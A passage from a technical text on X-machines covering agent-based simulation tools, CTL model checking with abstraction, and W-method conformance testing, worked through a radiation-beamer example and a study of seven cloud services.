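The single machine differs from an ordinary stream X-machine only in that it can take a step without reading an input or producing an output, as Bălănescu and colleagues mention in a note. This undermines another result in the same paper, that the single machine is deterministic if all its components are. If two components can each act without reading an input, the single machine can move the first, the second or both, so three of its functions apply at the same time. The proof shows only that each function leads to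 one next state, and omits the condition that the functions' domains must not overlap. Anyone who wants to use a testing method for deterministic machines therefore has to fix the order in which the components act.

### Agents that appear and vanish

In a communicating X-machine system, the agents and the connections between them are fixed from the start. Kefalas and Stamatopoulou (2010), in *Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, found this awkward when they modelled insects and swarms. When a hungry Pharaoh ant meets one that has food, the second may share it. In their model, the second ant's giveFood function sends an amount to the hungry ant's takeEnoughFood function. Any two ants might meet, so a colony of 1,000 would need 999,000 one-way connections, nearly all of them unused at any moment.

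Another case is ANTS, a NASA concept for exploring asteroids with a swarm of small spacecraft. Leaders set goals, workers take measurements and messengers pass information between them. The swarm is supposed to keep working even if many craft are destroyed, but a communicating X-machine system has no operation for removing a lost worker or connecting its messenger to another craft.

P systems, a model of computation inspired by living cells, can do this. A cell contains objects, and rules can transform the objects or move them between cells. In a population P system, rules can also make a cell divide or die and can create bonds between cells. This suits a growing tumour, where stem cells keep dividing and other cells age and die. Kefalas and Stamatopoulou compare what the two models support directly:

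| Feature | Communicating X-machines | Population P systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for an agent's reactions | yes | no |
| Rich data, such as beliefs and messages | yes | no |
| Verifying and testing one agent | yes | no |
| Communication through the environment | no | yes |
| Adding and removing agents | no | yes |
| Changing who can communicate | no | yes |
| Verifying and testing the whole system | no | no |

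Their answer, a framework called OPERAS, separates an agent's behaviour from its place in the system. In one version, an X-machine determines each agent's behaviour, and rules like those of a P system add or remove agents and connections. One rule for the asteroid swarm might be "if a worker is lost, remove it and its connections". This makes systems that change much easier to describe, but not easier to verify. In 2010 Kefalas and Stamatopoulou thought verifying a complete multi-agent system looked like "an insurmountable obstacle", because the interactions make the number of states grow exponentially.

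### Agents that move

An ordinary X-machine can store an agent's position in its memory, as two of the foraging models do. But every modeller does this differently, so a simulator cannot identify which memory entries are coordinates. Petreska and colleagues therefore define a spatial X-machine, a 13-tuple that adds five components to the usual eight: the current position, the initial position, the current direction, the initial direction and a set of elementary movements. The movements are turning to a given direction, going forward a given distance and going to a given point.

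A spatial X-machine is no more powerful than an ordinary one, since we can always move the position and direction back into the memory. Keeping them separate lets a program turn the model into an animation automatically.

Verification becomes harder if it includes positions. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares with 360 directions, one agent has 3.6 million combinations of position and direction, and two agents have about 13 trillion. Petreska and colleagues advise leaving position and direction out of model checking and testing. This makes the task feasible but excludes questions such as whether two robots can collide, and for many robots avoiding collisions is the most important safety property. For these questions they suggest watching simulations, which can reveal a collision but cannot rule one out.

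Sakellariou and colleagues wrote TXStates, an extension to the popular multi-agent simulation program NetLogo that lets a modeller describe agents as stream X-machines. Each processing function returns either a signal that it does not apply or the agent's actions and the changes to its memory. NetLogo provides the environment, but the modeller still has to write the code that turns it into inputs for each agent.

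### Large simulations and current tools

FLAME, the Flexible Large-scale Agent Modelling Environment, is for much larger populations. The University of Sheffield developed it with the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory. Greenough, Chin and colleagues explain that the modeller defines the agents and writes their actions in C, and FLAME generates a program that runs on one processor or many.

FLAME's agents are communicating X-machines that post messages on a shared board, which holds them during a time step, so each pair of agents does not need a separate connection. *Converting a Systems Dynamic Model to an Agent-based model* (2014) uses FLAME to simulate how the protein Bicoid forms a gradient in a fruit fly embryo. An agent can die, which in this model happens when its remaining life falls below 0.001. The modellers chose this threshold, and the time at which the source of the protein begins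 to decay, by trying different values and keeping those that brought the results closest to those of another simulation. The similarity between the two simulations is therefore weak evidence that the agent model is right.

The best-known use of FLAME is probably EURACE, a model of the European economy. Deissenberg, van der Hoog and Dawid (2008) describe its structure in *EURACE*, and a report by the EURACE project discusses parallel simulations with millions of agents. In *The EURACE Agent-Based Economic Model*, Chin, Worth and colleagues (2012) cover optimising the model for one processor and for many.

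FLAME GPU runs such models on graphics cards, which can update many agents at once. According to *A Survey on Agent-based Simulation using Hardware Accelerators* (2018), modellers specified the agents' states as X-machines in a structured text file but had to program the transitions by hand. *Agent-based simulator of dynamic flood-people interactions* (2019) uses both kinds of agent that FLAME GPU offered. Agents with fixed positions form a square grid, while the others can move, and their number can change within the limit of the card's memory.

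FLAME and FLAME GPU can thus simulate agents that appear, vanish and move, and far more of them than a model checker could handle. But each run shows only one course of events, and the agents' functions are ordinary program code, without the explicit guards that make the beamer easy to check.

Of the tools described here, only FLAME GPU has clear signs of maintenance in 2026. FLAME GPU 2 is a complete rewrite for C++ and Python. Its fifth release candidate, from the University of Sheffield, supports Python 3.14 and version 13 of CUDA, the software for programming NVIDIA's graphics cards. *Towards In Silico Cancer Therapy Design* (2026) uses an earlier release candidate to simulate signalling inside cells and the effects of a cancer drug. The licence has changed from the permissive MIT licence to a choice between the AGPL, which can require companies to publish their own code, and a commercial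 licence.

X-System and its counterpart for communicating machines appear to have no maintained public release. TXStates relies on a feature introduced in NetLogo 5, so users should check that it works with the current version.

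## Checking an X-machine model for required properties

A model checker must search a graph of states to cover every run of an X-machine. The beamer's diagram can't serve as this graph because its three control states leave out the charge, and the most important requirement is that the charge never exceeds 30 mV. Eleftherakis and Kefalas therefore first flatten the X-machine by pairing its control states with the values of its memory.

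### Flattening the beamer

If Q is the set of control states and the memory variables take their values from M₁, …, Mₙ, the candidate states of the flat graph are

S = Q × M₁ × … × Mₙ

The graph has a transition from (q, m) to (q′, m′) on input σ if some processing function φ satisfies φ(σ, m) = (γ, m′) and F(q, φ) = q′.

The beamer's maximum stays at 30, so the candidates are the 12 combinations of control state and charge counted earlier. To find which can occur, we start from the initial state, try each button, and write down any new state. We then do the same from each new state until we find no more.

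| State | "charge" leads to | "beam" leads to | "reset" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready, 0 | charging, 10 | ready, 0 | ready, 0 |
| charging, 10 | charging, 20 | charging, 10 | ready, 0 |
| charging, 20 | charging, 30 | charging, 20 | ready, 0 |
| charging, 30 | charging, 30 | beaming, 0 | ready, 0 |
| beaming, 0 | beaming, 0 | beaming, 0 | ready, 0 |

The search finds five states. The charge is at most 30 in each of them, so it never exceeds 30, however long the run. The table has no empty cells, so the machine always has a response.

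### Unreachable states that survive

Eleftherakis and Kefalas construct the graph differently. They list the transitions from all 12 candidate states, then delete those from every non-initial state that no transition leads to. States left without transitions are removed. In the beamer, this removes "ready" with a charge of 30 and "beaming" with charges of 10, 20 and 30.

Their diagram of the result shows the correct five states, but their rule leaves eight. The other three are "charging" with a charge of 0 and "ready" with charges of 10 and 20. The beamer can never be in any of these states, but pressing "beam" there would trigger reject_beam, which leads back to the same state. Each of the three therefore has an incoming transition from itself, so the rule keeps it. Applying the rule repeatedly wouldn't remove them, and the rule would also keep any two unreachable states that lead to each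 other.

The extra states don't affect the check of "the charge never exceeds 30", which is true in all 12 candidate states. They do affect the check of "whenever the machine is ready, its charge is 0", which is true of the beamer but false in two of the extra states. Eleftherakis and Kefalas explain "always" as truth in every state of the state space, so a checker that took all 12 candidates as the state space would report an error that cannot happen. To avoid this, we have to build the state space by searching forward from the initial state.

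The standard definition of "always" also avoids the false alarm, because it considers only paths that begin in the initial state. Forward search is still worthwhile because it never builds the unreachable states. With a maximum of 300 mV, it visits 32 states instead of listing 93.

### Asking questions about the graph

The first four formulas below are Eleftherakis and Kefalas's examples. The letter c stands for the charge.

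| Formula | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AG(c ≤ 30) | true | it holds in all five states |
| AF(c < 30) | true | the charge is 0 at the start |
| EG(c = 0) | true | the nurse may press nothing but "reset" |
| EF(c = 30) | true | three presses of "charge" are enough |
| AG AF(c < 30) | false | at 30, the nurse may press "charge" for ever |
| AG(beaming → c = 30) | false | the charge drops to 0 as the beam starts |
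| AG EF(ready) | true | "reset" works everywhere |

The second formula is true because its condition holds at the first moment of each run, so it does not constrain later moments. To require that the charge always comes down again, we need AG AF(c < 30), which is false.

For AG(beaming → c = 30), a model checker would return the counterexample "charge, charge, charge, beam". The fault is in the formula, which is a poor translation of "the machine beams only at full charge". That requirement concerns the moment when the beam starts, so a better formula is AG(¬beaming ∧ c < 30 → AX ¬beaming), which the machine satisfies.

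*Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) describes how a checker computes such results. For EF(c = 30), the checker starts with the set of states where the charge is 30 and repeatedly adds states that have a transition into the set. It adds "charging" at 20, then "charging" at 10, then "ready", then "beaming". The set now includes the initial state, so the formula is true. For EG(c = 0), the checker starts with all states where the charge is 0 and repeatedly removes those with no successor in the set. Both "ready" and "beaming" have transitions back to themselves, so it removes neither. To check AG p, it computes EF(¬p) and negates the result.

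### Quantifying over memory values

XmCTL (Eleftherakis and Kefalas, 2008) is a version of CTL for X-machines that adds two quantifiers over the memory. Mx p means p is true for all memory values possible in a control state, and mx p means it is true for at least one. M(i) is the i-th memory variable, so in the beamer M(1) is the maximum and M(2) is the charge. In the charging state, mx(M(2) = 30) is true and Mx(M(2) = 30) is false. Sobolev proposed a separate logic for the same purpose in *Using X-CTL logic to implement formal verification of X-machines* (2010).

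A "possible" memory value must be one that the machine can reach from its initial state. Formally, the buffer's memory may contain any set of items with any capacity, including six items with a capacity of five. If Mx covered such values, no buffer would pass a check that it stays within its capacity. When Mx covers only reachable values, AG Mx p means the same as AG p on the flat graph. AG mx p, however, differs from AG p. For example, AG mx(M(2) ≤ 10) means that every control state the beamer can reach can occur with a charge of 10 or less. This is true, although AG(M(2) ≤ 10) is false.

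Eleftherakis and colleagues give this formula for the buffer, where M(1) is the set of items and M(2) the capacity:

AG Mx(card(M(1)) ≤ M(2))

The required property is that the buffer never holds more items than it has room for. The guard of add_item uses "at most" in the mathematical definition but "less than" in the code, so the two describe different buffers.

The formula is true with either guard. The buffer starts empty. With "at most", add_item leaves it with no more items than its capacity, and with "less than", it leaves at least one place free. The function become_full adds the item that takes the last place, and the remaining functions add nothing. The number of items therefore never exceeds the capacity, so checking this property cannot reveal the discrepancy.

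A property that links the memory to the control state does reveal it:

AG(card(M(1)) = M(2) → full)

This is true with "less than", but with "at most" it is false for a capacity of five, because the flat graph then contains the state "non-empty, 5 items". If we record only the number of items, the graph has seven states instead of six.

### Too many states

The checking algorithm's running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous even for a single agent. As Jamroga and Penczek point out, r true-or-false variables give 2ʳ states. If 20 different items could turn up at our buffer, it could contain 21,700 different sets of up to five. The buffer's code actually allows any natural number as an item's identifier, so the number of sets is infinite.

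Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, describe how the number of states that model checking could handle grew. The example from 1983 was a communication protocol with 20 states. Special languages for describing models raised the number to several thousand. Binary decision diagrams raised it to 10²⁰, and later refinements to more than 10¹⁰⁰. By also merging data values, Clarke and colleagues verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

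A binary decision diagram represents a whole set of states as one graph of yes-or-no questions, in which states that lead to the same questions share a branch. The order of the questions can make the graph tiny or too large to be useful. Jamroga and Penczek's example is the formula x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, which is true if both variables in some pair are true. With ten pairs, asking about the members of each pair together takes about 20 nodes, while asking about all the first members before any of the second takes about 2,000. The large numbers of states that Clarke and colleagues report may therefore not be achievable for an arbitrary agent, whose memory may be much less regular than a circuit's.

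Bounded model checking instead gives up completeness by searching only paths of at most k steps. It translates the claim that such a path shows a given behaviour into a formula of ordinary logic and passes it to a solver, which makes it good at finding errors. With k = 2, however, it would miss that the beamer can reach a charge of 30, which takes three presses. Finding no counterexample within k steps proves a universal property only if k is large enough to cover the whole graph.

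### Unbounded memory

If the memory has no limit, forward search may never finish, and no cleverer method can replace it in every case. To see why, we can build an X-machine whose memory is a pair of natural numbers (x, y). Its only input is "tick", its only output is "done", and it has these functions:

- inc₁ adds 1 to x.
- dec₁ subtracts 1 from x, if x > 0.
- zero₁ leaves the memory unchanged, if x = 0.
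- inc₂, dec₂ and zero₂ do the same for y.

Every control state except "halt" has either one arrow, labelled inc₁ or inc₂, or two arrows, labelled dec and zero, for the same counter. The machine is therefore deterministic, and it is a two-counter machine written as an X-machine.

This machine can multiply. Let x start at 0 and y at n. In state A, dec₂ leads to B and zero₂ leads to "halt". In B, inc₁ leads to C, and in C, inc₁ leads back to A. Each round subtracts 1 from y and adds 2 to x, so the machine halts with x = 2n. For n = 3, it takes ten ticks.

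In *Counter Machines and the Border of Effective Computation*, Totzke (2026) sets doubling as an exercise and then asks about multiplying by 3, 5 and 7. These multiplications are useful because one counter can store several numbers at once, such as a, b and c in the number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ. Doubling this number adds 1 to a, and testing whether it is even shows whether a is above 0. Two counters can therefore imitate many, and enough counters can imitate any computer program.

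No model checker can decide EF(halt) for every X-machine, because such a checker could decide whether any given program ever stops, and Turing's halting problem is undecidable. Dudenhefner, in *Undecidability.CounterMachines.CM2 undec*, gives a computer-checked proof that halting is undecidable for two-counter machines. AG(¬halt) is the negation of EF(halt), so even simple safety properties are undecidable for X-machines with unbounded memory.

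The same reduction works for other models. Mitra uses it in *Reachability analysis* for rectangular hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with continuously changing quantities. *Undecidability of the Secrecy Problem* uses it for security protocols.

Because the problem is undecidable, no method works for all such machines, but we can still prove properties of a particular one, as we did for the buffer, whose set of possible items is infinite. According to Totzke, automatic checking also becomes possible again under some restrictions, such as using a single counter, limiting the tests for zero or allowing imprecise updates. Limiting the size of the memory works too, but even two 32-bit counters have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of values.

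### Dropping, merging and capping variables

Eleftherakis and Kefalas suggest leaving out memory variables that the property doesn't mention, including those with infinitely many possible values. They also suggest dividing a continuous range into steps and assuming a maximum for a number that can grow without limit. Each change can make checking feasible, but what a result on the smaller model proves depends on which change was made.

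Suppose we drop the charge from the model to check a property of the beamer's control states. The guards still refer to the charge, and if we evaluated them with its initial value of 0, the beam function would never apply and we would wrongly conclude that the machine never beams. The safe treatment is to keep every transition that at least one value of the charge allows, which Grumberg calls existential abstraction. From "charging", for example, the abstract machine can stay in "charging", go to "beaming" or return to "ready".

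The resulting graph has three states and contains a counterpart of every run of the beamer, so any universal property (one about all paths) that is true in the graph is also true of the beamer. An example of a universal property is AG(ready → AX ¬beaming), which means that the beam never starts directly from "ready". The graph also contains runs that the beamer cannot perform, such as pressing "charge" once and then beaming.

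A universal property that is false in the small graph may still be true of the beamer. For example, "The machine is not beaming after two presses" is false in the graph but true of the beamer. By contrast, an existential property that is false in the small graph is also false of the beamer. If it is true in the graph, it may still be false of the beamer, as is the case for "The machine can be beaming after two presses".

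To check for a false alarm, we replay the counterexample on the full model. After one press of "charge", the real charge is 10 and the machine rejects the beam. The small graph gave a false alarm because it ignored whether the charge was at its maximum, so we add that distinction and check again. Three classes of charge (none, partial and full) give four reachable states, and "not beaming after two presses" is now true. The graph still has four states if the maximum is 300.

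Whether a property is preserved when states are merged depends on its path quantifier, not on whether it is a safety or a liveness property. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) lists safety and liveness properties of both the universal and the existential kind. Universal liveness properties tend to cause more false alarms, however, because merging states creates loops. In our four-state graph, the charge can stay "partial" forever even if the nurse keeps pressing "charge", because the step from 10 to 20 has become a loop.

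Some variables can be dropped without affecting the check. For example, if the beamer also counted the beams it had delivered, but no guard read the count and no other variable depended on it, we could remove the count without changing the truth value of any CTL property of the rest of the model. Clarke and colleagues prove a general version for merged values, provided the program's operations never treat two merged values differently. Eleftherakis and Kefalas write that their reduced machine has exactly the states needed for checking. This is true when the dropped variable is like the beam count, but not when it is the charge.

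Capping has the opposite effect if we cut off all runs that go past the maximum. Every remaining run is real, so any error found in one is real too. But a universal property may fail beyond the cap, so proving it for the capped model isn't enough unless we also prove that the number never exceeds the cap.

Letting the number stick at its maximum is worse. Suppose an unlimited buffer receives three items but the model counts only to two. After two removals, the model's buffer is empty while the real one still has an item, so the model allows an impossible run and misses a real one. Rounding a continuous quantity to the nearest step can cause the same errors. We can fix both problems by letting the top value mean "two or more", or each step mean a range, and keeping every transition that at least one value in the range allows.

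| Simplification | Universal property true in the small model | Existential property true in the small model | Mixed property, such as AG EF(ready) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropping a variable that affects nothing else | true of the original | true of the original | same result |
| merging values and keeping all their transitions | true of the original | unknown | unknown |
| cutting off runs at a cap | unknown | true of the original | unknown |
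| sticking at a cap, or rounding | unknown | unknown | unknown |

### Verified agents can still deadlock

Eleftherakis and colleagues write that their method, which verifies each agent before connecting it to others, assures the agents' desired properties in the final product. They also write that model checking still has to be extended to communicating X-machines. Their claim about the final product is too strong until somebody checks the connected system.

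Like the two users of the shared computer, processes that must act jointly can each be correct and still get stuck together. In the products of processes that Jamroga and Penczek describe, each process moves independently except in shared actions, which the processes involved must perform together. If a seller repeats the shared actions "payment, delivery" and a buyer repeats them as "delivery, payment", each can continue for ever alone, but together they cannot take a single step, because the seller is waiting for the payment and the buyer for the goods.

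The same thing can happen with the robots and buffers. Robot A takes items from buffer 1 and puts them in buffer 2. Robot B takes items from buffer 2 and returns those that need more work to buffer 1, which also receives new items from outside. Each buffer holds up to two items. Suppose both buffers are full, A has an item ready for buffer 2, and B has one ready for buffer 1. Both robots are blocked, because A can continue only after B takes an item from buffer 2, and B can continue only after A takes one from buffer 1.

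Checked alone, each robot passes AG EF(ready), because the checker assumes that any input can arrive, including the message that the output buffer has a free place. In the connected system, that message arrives only if another machine makes room. Connecting an agent thus removes some of its runs, as restricting the environment of an open system does, so AG EF(ready) can fail. "Eventually" properties can fail too, since an agent may now have to wait for ever halfway through a run. (Checking an agent against every possible environment is a stricter test, which comes later.)

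To find the problem, we have to search the combined machine. This is easy with two robots and two buffers, since there are only 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 candidate states if we record only the number of items. The search becomes difficult with many agents, and CTL checking for systems of concurrent processes is PSPACE-complete.

We also have to choose the right property to check. Checking that some transition is always possible would miss the blocked robots, because buffer 1 can keep rejecting new items from outside. AG EF(A is ready) would catch them, but because it is a mixed property, any simplification of the model has to be exact.

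## Testing whether the program matches the model

The proof that the beamer's charge never exceeds 30 mV is about the model. It applies to the program only if the program responds to every sequence of button presses as the model does, and a tester can try only finitely many sequences.

Passing a finite set of tests does not by itself prove a program correct, because whichever tests we choose, somebody could write a program that passes them all and fails another. Hierons and Harman (2004) explain in *Testing conformance of a deterministic implementation against a non-deterministic stream X-machine* that the X-machine method's proof of correctness also depends on assumptions about the program that we have to establish separately.

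Let f be the function from input sequences to output sequences that the model computes, and f′ the one the program computes. A finite set X of input sequences is a test set for a class C of programs if, for every program in C,

f(s) = f′(s) for all s in X ⟹ f(s) = f′(s) for all s

No finite test set X works if the class C contains every program. We therefore need a class C small enough for a finite test set to exist, and a reason to believe our program belongs to C.

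### The W-method

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) assumes that the program behaves like a finite state machine with at most a given number of states. An operation error is a wrong output, and a transfer error is a wrong next state. Testing every transition once reveals all operation errors but can miss transfer errors. For example, if somebody presses a button while the beam is on, and the program correctly displays "still beaming" but wrongly returns to the ready state, a test that stops there will still pass.

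To see how the W-method finds such errors, we can treat the beamer's six processing functions as mere labels on its arrows. The result is a plain finite automaton, called the associated automaton. For now, let's pretend that the tester can request any function and see whether it runs. The tests have three parts:

- The state cover S contains a sequence that leads to each state. For the beamer, Eleftherakis and Kefalas use the empty sequence ε for "ready", "charge" for "charging", and "charge, beam" for "beaming".
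- From each of these states, the tester tries every function, including those that should not run there.
- The characterization set W identifies the state in which the program ends up. For the beamer, W contains reject_charge and continue_beaming. Only the charging state allows reject_charge, only the beaming state allows continue_beaming, and the ready state allows neither.

The transfer error above shows up in the test "charge, beam, continue_beaming, continue_beaming". The last function should run, but the faulty program is back in the ready state, where that function can't run.

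The program may also have more states than the model. If it has up to k extra states, the tester has to try longer sequences between S and W:

Xₖ = S({ε} ∪ Φ ∪ Φ² ∪ … ∪ Φᵏ⁺¹)W

Here Φⁱ is the set of all sequences of i functions, and writing sets side by side means joining their sequences in every combination. The beamer has 3 cover sequences, 6 functions and 2 characterizing functions.

| Extra states | Calculation | Sequences at most | Without duplicates |
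|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × (1 + 6) × 2 | 42 | 38 |
| 1 | 3 × (1 + 6 + 36) × 2 | 258 | 230 |
| 2 | 3 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216) × 2 | 1,554 | 1,382 |

The duplicates arise because, for example, "charge" is both a cover sequence and a function that the tester tries after ε.

A length of k + 1 is enough to test every extra state. If the program passes the shorter tests, the cover already reaches as many different states as the model has. A shortest route never visits a state twice, so each of the k extra states is at most k functions away from one of these. One more function follows each arrow out of the extra state, and W checks where it leads. W was made for the model's states, so it might not distinguish the extra ones, but Chow proved that the longer sequences ending in W do. Each additional step separates at least one more state, until all the different states are separated.

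Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, deriving the tests from each design and comparing its responses with the requirements. A graphics command language with 7 states needed about 400 sequences, which revealed four operation errors and four transfer errors. A process control module with 5 states needed 48, and one of them exposed an error that tests covering every arrow, or even every pair of consecutive arrows, could have missed. The third design, for telephone switching, needed 135 sequences after simplification, but the check was never finished.

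### The theorem for stream X-machines

A tester can choose only the input, and the function that runs depends on the memory as well. In the 1990s, Florentin Ipate and Mike Holcombe extended the W-method to stream X-machines by adding a test function t, which translates sequences of functions into sequences of inputs.

The test function follows the sequence through the model and picks an input that triggers each function in turn. If the model doesn't allow a function in the current state, the test function picks an input that would trigger it if it were allowed, then stops. For example, the model can't run "charge" while beaming. The sequence "charge, beam, charge, reset" therefore becomes three inputs, and the last one checks that "charge" is absent in that state.

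*Testing*, a chapter on the X-machine method, states the theorem with these premises:

1. The model is a deterministic stream X-machine.
2. Its associated automaton is minimal, so no two of its states allow exactly the same sequences of functions.
3. The functions are input complete. For every function φ and every memory value m, some input σ triggers φ:
   ∀φ ∈ Φ, ∀m ∈ M, ∃σ ∈ Σ: (σ, m) ∈ dom φ
4. The functions are output distinguishable. If φ₁(σ, m) = (γ, m₁) and φ₂(σ, m) = (γ, m₂) for some input σ, memory m and output γ, then φ₁ = φ₂.
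5. The program also behaves like a deterministic stream X-machine, with the same processing functions and the same initial memory.
6. The program's associated automaton, once minimised, has at most k more states than the model's.

The method also implicitly assumes that the tester can reliably return the program to its initial state and memory before each test. If all these assumptions hold and the program's outputs match the model's on every input sequence in t(Xₖ), they match on every possible input sequence.

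Input completeness and output distinguishability are called design-for-test conditions because the designer has to build them in. *Integration Testing of Heterotic Systems* (Gheorghe and Stannett, 2014) also counts determinism among them.

The proof uses the outputs to determine which functions the program ran. The model and the program start with the same memory. If their first outputs agree, output distinguishability implies that both ran the same function. That function is correct by assumption, so it leaves the same memory in both. The second output then identifies the second function, and so on. Matching outputs therefore show that both automata allow and refuse the same sequences in Xₖ, which by Chow's theorem implies that the automata are equivalent.

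### The beamer needs extra inputs

The beamer is deterministic, its automaton is minimal, and each of its functions displays a different message. But it is not input-complete, because only "reset" has an input that triggers it at every charge level. For example, no input triggers "charge" at full charge or "beam" below full charge.

As a result, we can't even run the cover sequence "charge, beam". One press of "charge" brings the charge to 10 mV, and pressing "beam" then triggers reject_beam. Eleftherakis and Kefalas state the completeness condition and then apply the method to the beamer without mentioning that the machine violates it. Their sample test, "charge, reset, charge", isn't in the set that their formula gives either, since every sequence in that set ends with a function from W. (The same three button presses can still come out of "charge, reset, continue_beaming", because the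 charge button is a valid input for continue_beaming when the charge is 0.)

The usual remedy is to add test-only inputs. For example, the input "test beam" triggers the beam function at any charge. The beamer needs five such inputs, one for every function except reset. Each triggers only one function, so the machine stays deterministic. With these inputs, the test function can translate all 38 sequences. It stops at the first missing function, so at most 26 different tests remain for a program without extra states.

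These inputs have drawbacks. A medical device that accepts "test beam" can fire its beam at the wrong charge, so somebody has to remove the input before a hospital uses the machine. The delivered program is then not the one that passed the tests. Simons, Bogdanov and Holcombe object to instrumented code for this reason in *Complete Functional Testing using Object Machines*. The engineer also has to decide what each function does in situations that never occur in normal use, such as charging at full charge, and implement that behaviour correctly.

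A less obvious drawback is that test-only inputs can make a working program fail its tests. Suppose a programmer merges "ready" and "charging" into one state. Nobody could tell using the normal buttons, because at a charge of 0 both states respond to all three buttons with the same messages, and any press that raises the charge leads to "charging" anyway. But a test-only input for reject_charge makes that function run in the merged state at the start, where the model forbids it, so the program fails. The model's automaton is minimal only if we count differences that no nurse can observe.

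We could instead reduce the number of incomplete functions. Simons and colleagues merge two stack functions, one that fills the last place and one that reports an overflow, into a single function that decides which to do. Merging "charge" and "reject_charge" in the same way gives a function that accepts the charge button whatever the current charge. But the merged function then decides between charging and rejecting, and the method assumes that this function is correct. We can't merge "beam" with "reject_beam", because they lead from "charging" to different states.

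### Dangerous programs that pass

*Testing* says the hardest premise to establish is that the processing functions are correct. Suppose the program's charge function correctly raises the charge from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20, but then raises it from 20 to 40. None of the 38 test sequences runs "charge" three times, so the function is never tested from 20 and the program passes. The patient still gets an overdose, even though the model satisfies "the charge never exceeds 30", the program has the right number of states, and all its arrows are correct.

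Somebody therefore has to test the functions or prove them correct first. A tester can treat a complicated function as a smaller X-machine and test it by the same method. For a simple function, the tester can divide the inputs and memory values into categories and try representatives of each, including the boundaries. Functions from a well-used library may already be trustworthy, though that judgement is not a proof.

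The bound on extra states is just as important. Suppose we assume there are none and run the 38 sequences on a program with correct functions and one hidden state, a second version of "beaming". The program enters this state when somebody presses "charge" or "beam" while the beam is on. There, it keeps displaying "still beaming" after further presses but ignores "reset", so a nurse who presses "beam" twice can no longer turn the beam off.

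The test set contains "charge, beam, continue_beaming" followed by either function from W. The hidden state lacks reject_charge and has continue_beaming, as the real beaming state does, so both tests pass. Continuing the sequence with "reset" would reveal the fault, but the test set includes that longer sequence only when we allow for one extra state.

Raising the bound to k covers only programs with up to k extra states. A program with k + 1 extra states can pass every test in Xₖ and still ignore "reset" after k + 1 additional presses. The test results would not show that the bound was too low.

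To help an engineer choose k, *Testing* suggests multiplying the numbers of values that the program's state variables can take. If the beamer's program has a mode with three values and one true-or-false flag, it has at most six states. That makes k = 3 and gives at most 9,330 sequences, which a computer can easily run.

This approach fails when a counter affects the program's control. Peleska (2008) gives the example of a fault that appears only after a counter overflows. If an 8-bit counter of button presses turns "beaming" into 256 states, the formula gives about 10²⁰⁰ sequences. We could treat the counter as memory, but then a function that goes wrong at one value of the counter is incorrect, and the theorem holds only if every function is correct. Hardware limits the number of states of any real program, but Peleska points out that this limit is far too large for practical testing.

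The theorem needs k to be the total number of redundant states in the program, but Simons and colleagues describe it as the number for each state of the model. Take a program with one redundant copy of "charging" and one of "beaming", where k is 1 by their description but 2 by the theorem. A premature press of "beam" leads to the copy of "charging". The next beam leads to the copy of "beaming", which ignores "reset". The fault first shows in "charge, reject_beam, beam, reset", which is among the 1,554 test sequences for k = 2 but not the 258 for k = 1.

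### Seven cloud services

In *A verified and optimized Stream X-Machine testing method*, Simons and Lefticaru (2020) applied a modified method to seven web services, from a login service to a program that calculates value added tax. They wanted companies that resell cloud services to be able to check whether one provider's service could replace another's.

Their tools first check some of the theorem's premises. For each operation, a verification tool divides the possible inputs and memory values into classes and checks that exactly one of the operation's functions applies to each class. In an early version of the model for one service, a document store, two functions both accepted document number 0. After the designer corrected this, the tool found a boundary case that no function accepted. Some of the store's operations had 81 classes, too many to check reliably by hand.

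Simons and Lefticaru don't require input completeness. They simulate the whole X-machine, including its memory, and keep only sequences that normal inputs can trigger. Their method requires the service to provide a reliable reset, a log of which function ran, and a "state oracle" that reports the current state. The log distinguishes functions even if their ordinary outputs are the same, and the oracle replaces W.

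The document store shows how quickly the number of sequences grows. It has 19 functions and two states, "logged out" and "logged in", so its state cover consists of ε and a successful login. The number of sequences depends on how many functions the tester tries after the cover:

- With one function, there are 1 + 19 + 19 = 39 sequences. Sixteen can't run, mostly because no document exists yet, and eight functions remain untested.
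- With up to two, there are 1 + 19 + 361 + 361 = 742. One function remains untested, the one that reports that a document is absent because somebody has deleted it.
- With up to three, there are 1 + 19 + 361 + 6,859 + 6,859 = 14,099. The tester can now store a document, delete it and ask for it, so every function runs at least once.

Most of the 14,099 sequences are unnecessary. The tool removed 8,102 that the guards made impossible and 4,826 that contained a request the service ignores, followed by further steps. It then merged shorter tests into longer ones that begin with the same steps, which left 1,077. The results for all seven services were:

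| Service | States | Functions after the cover | Sequences before pruning | Tests left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 22.2% |
| Account | 2 | 2 | 254 | 82 | 67.7% |
| Contact list | 3 | 3 | 4,126 | 520 | 87.4% |
| Holiday booking | 3 | 3 | 6,956 | 433 | 93.8% |
| Shopping cart | 4 | 2 | 703 | 199 | 71.7% |
| Document store | 2 | 3 | 14,099 | 1,077 | 92.4% |
| VAT clearance | 4 | 4 | 61,359 | 571 | 99.1% |

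Generating tests took about a third of a second on a laptop, even for the VAT service. The study measured how large the test suites were and how long they took to generate, but not how many planted faults they caught.

Passing the smaller suites also proves less than Simons and Lefticaru claim. Their proof relies on the original theorem, which requires input completeness, but their method doesn't require it. Suppose customers can close a bank account that still has money in it, and the program wrongly lets them withdraw the money afterwards. To reveal the fault, a test has to open the account, deposit money, close the account and withdraw. If two functions after the cover are enough to run everything in the model, as they were for the account service, the tool stops before it reaches this sequence. The original method would find the fault at once, because a test-only input would attempt a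 successful withdrawal from the closed account whatever its balance.

Removing sequences with ignored requests carries a similar risk. It is safe if an ignored request changes nothing. But a faulty program could enter a hidden state when it ignores a request, while its state oracle keeps reporting the usual state. Only tests that continue after the ignored request could reveal this, and the tool deletes them. It deleted 36,190 such sequences for the VAT service.

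### Weaker premises and checked proofs

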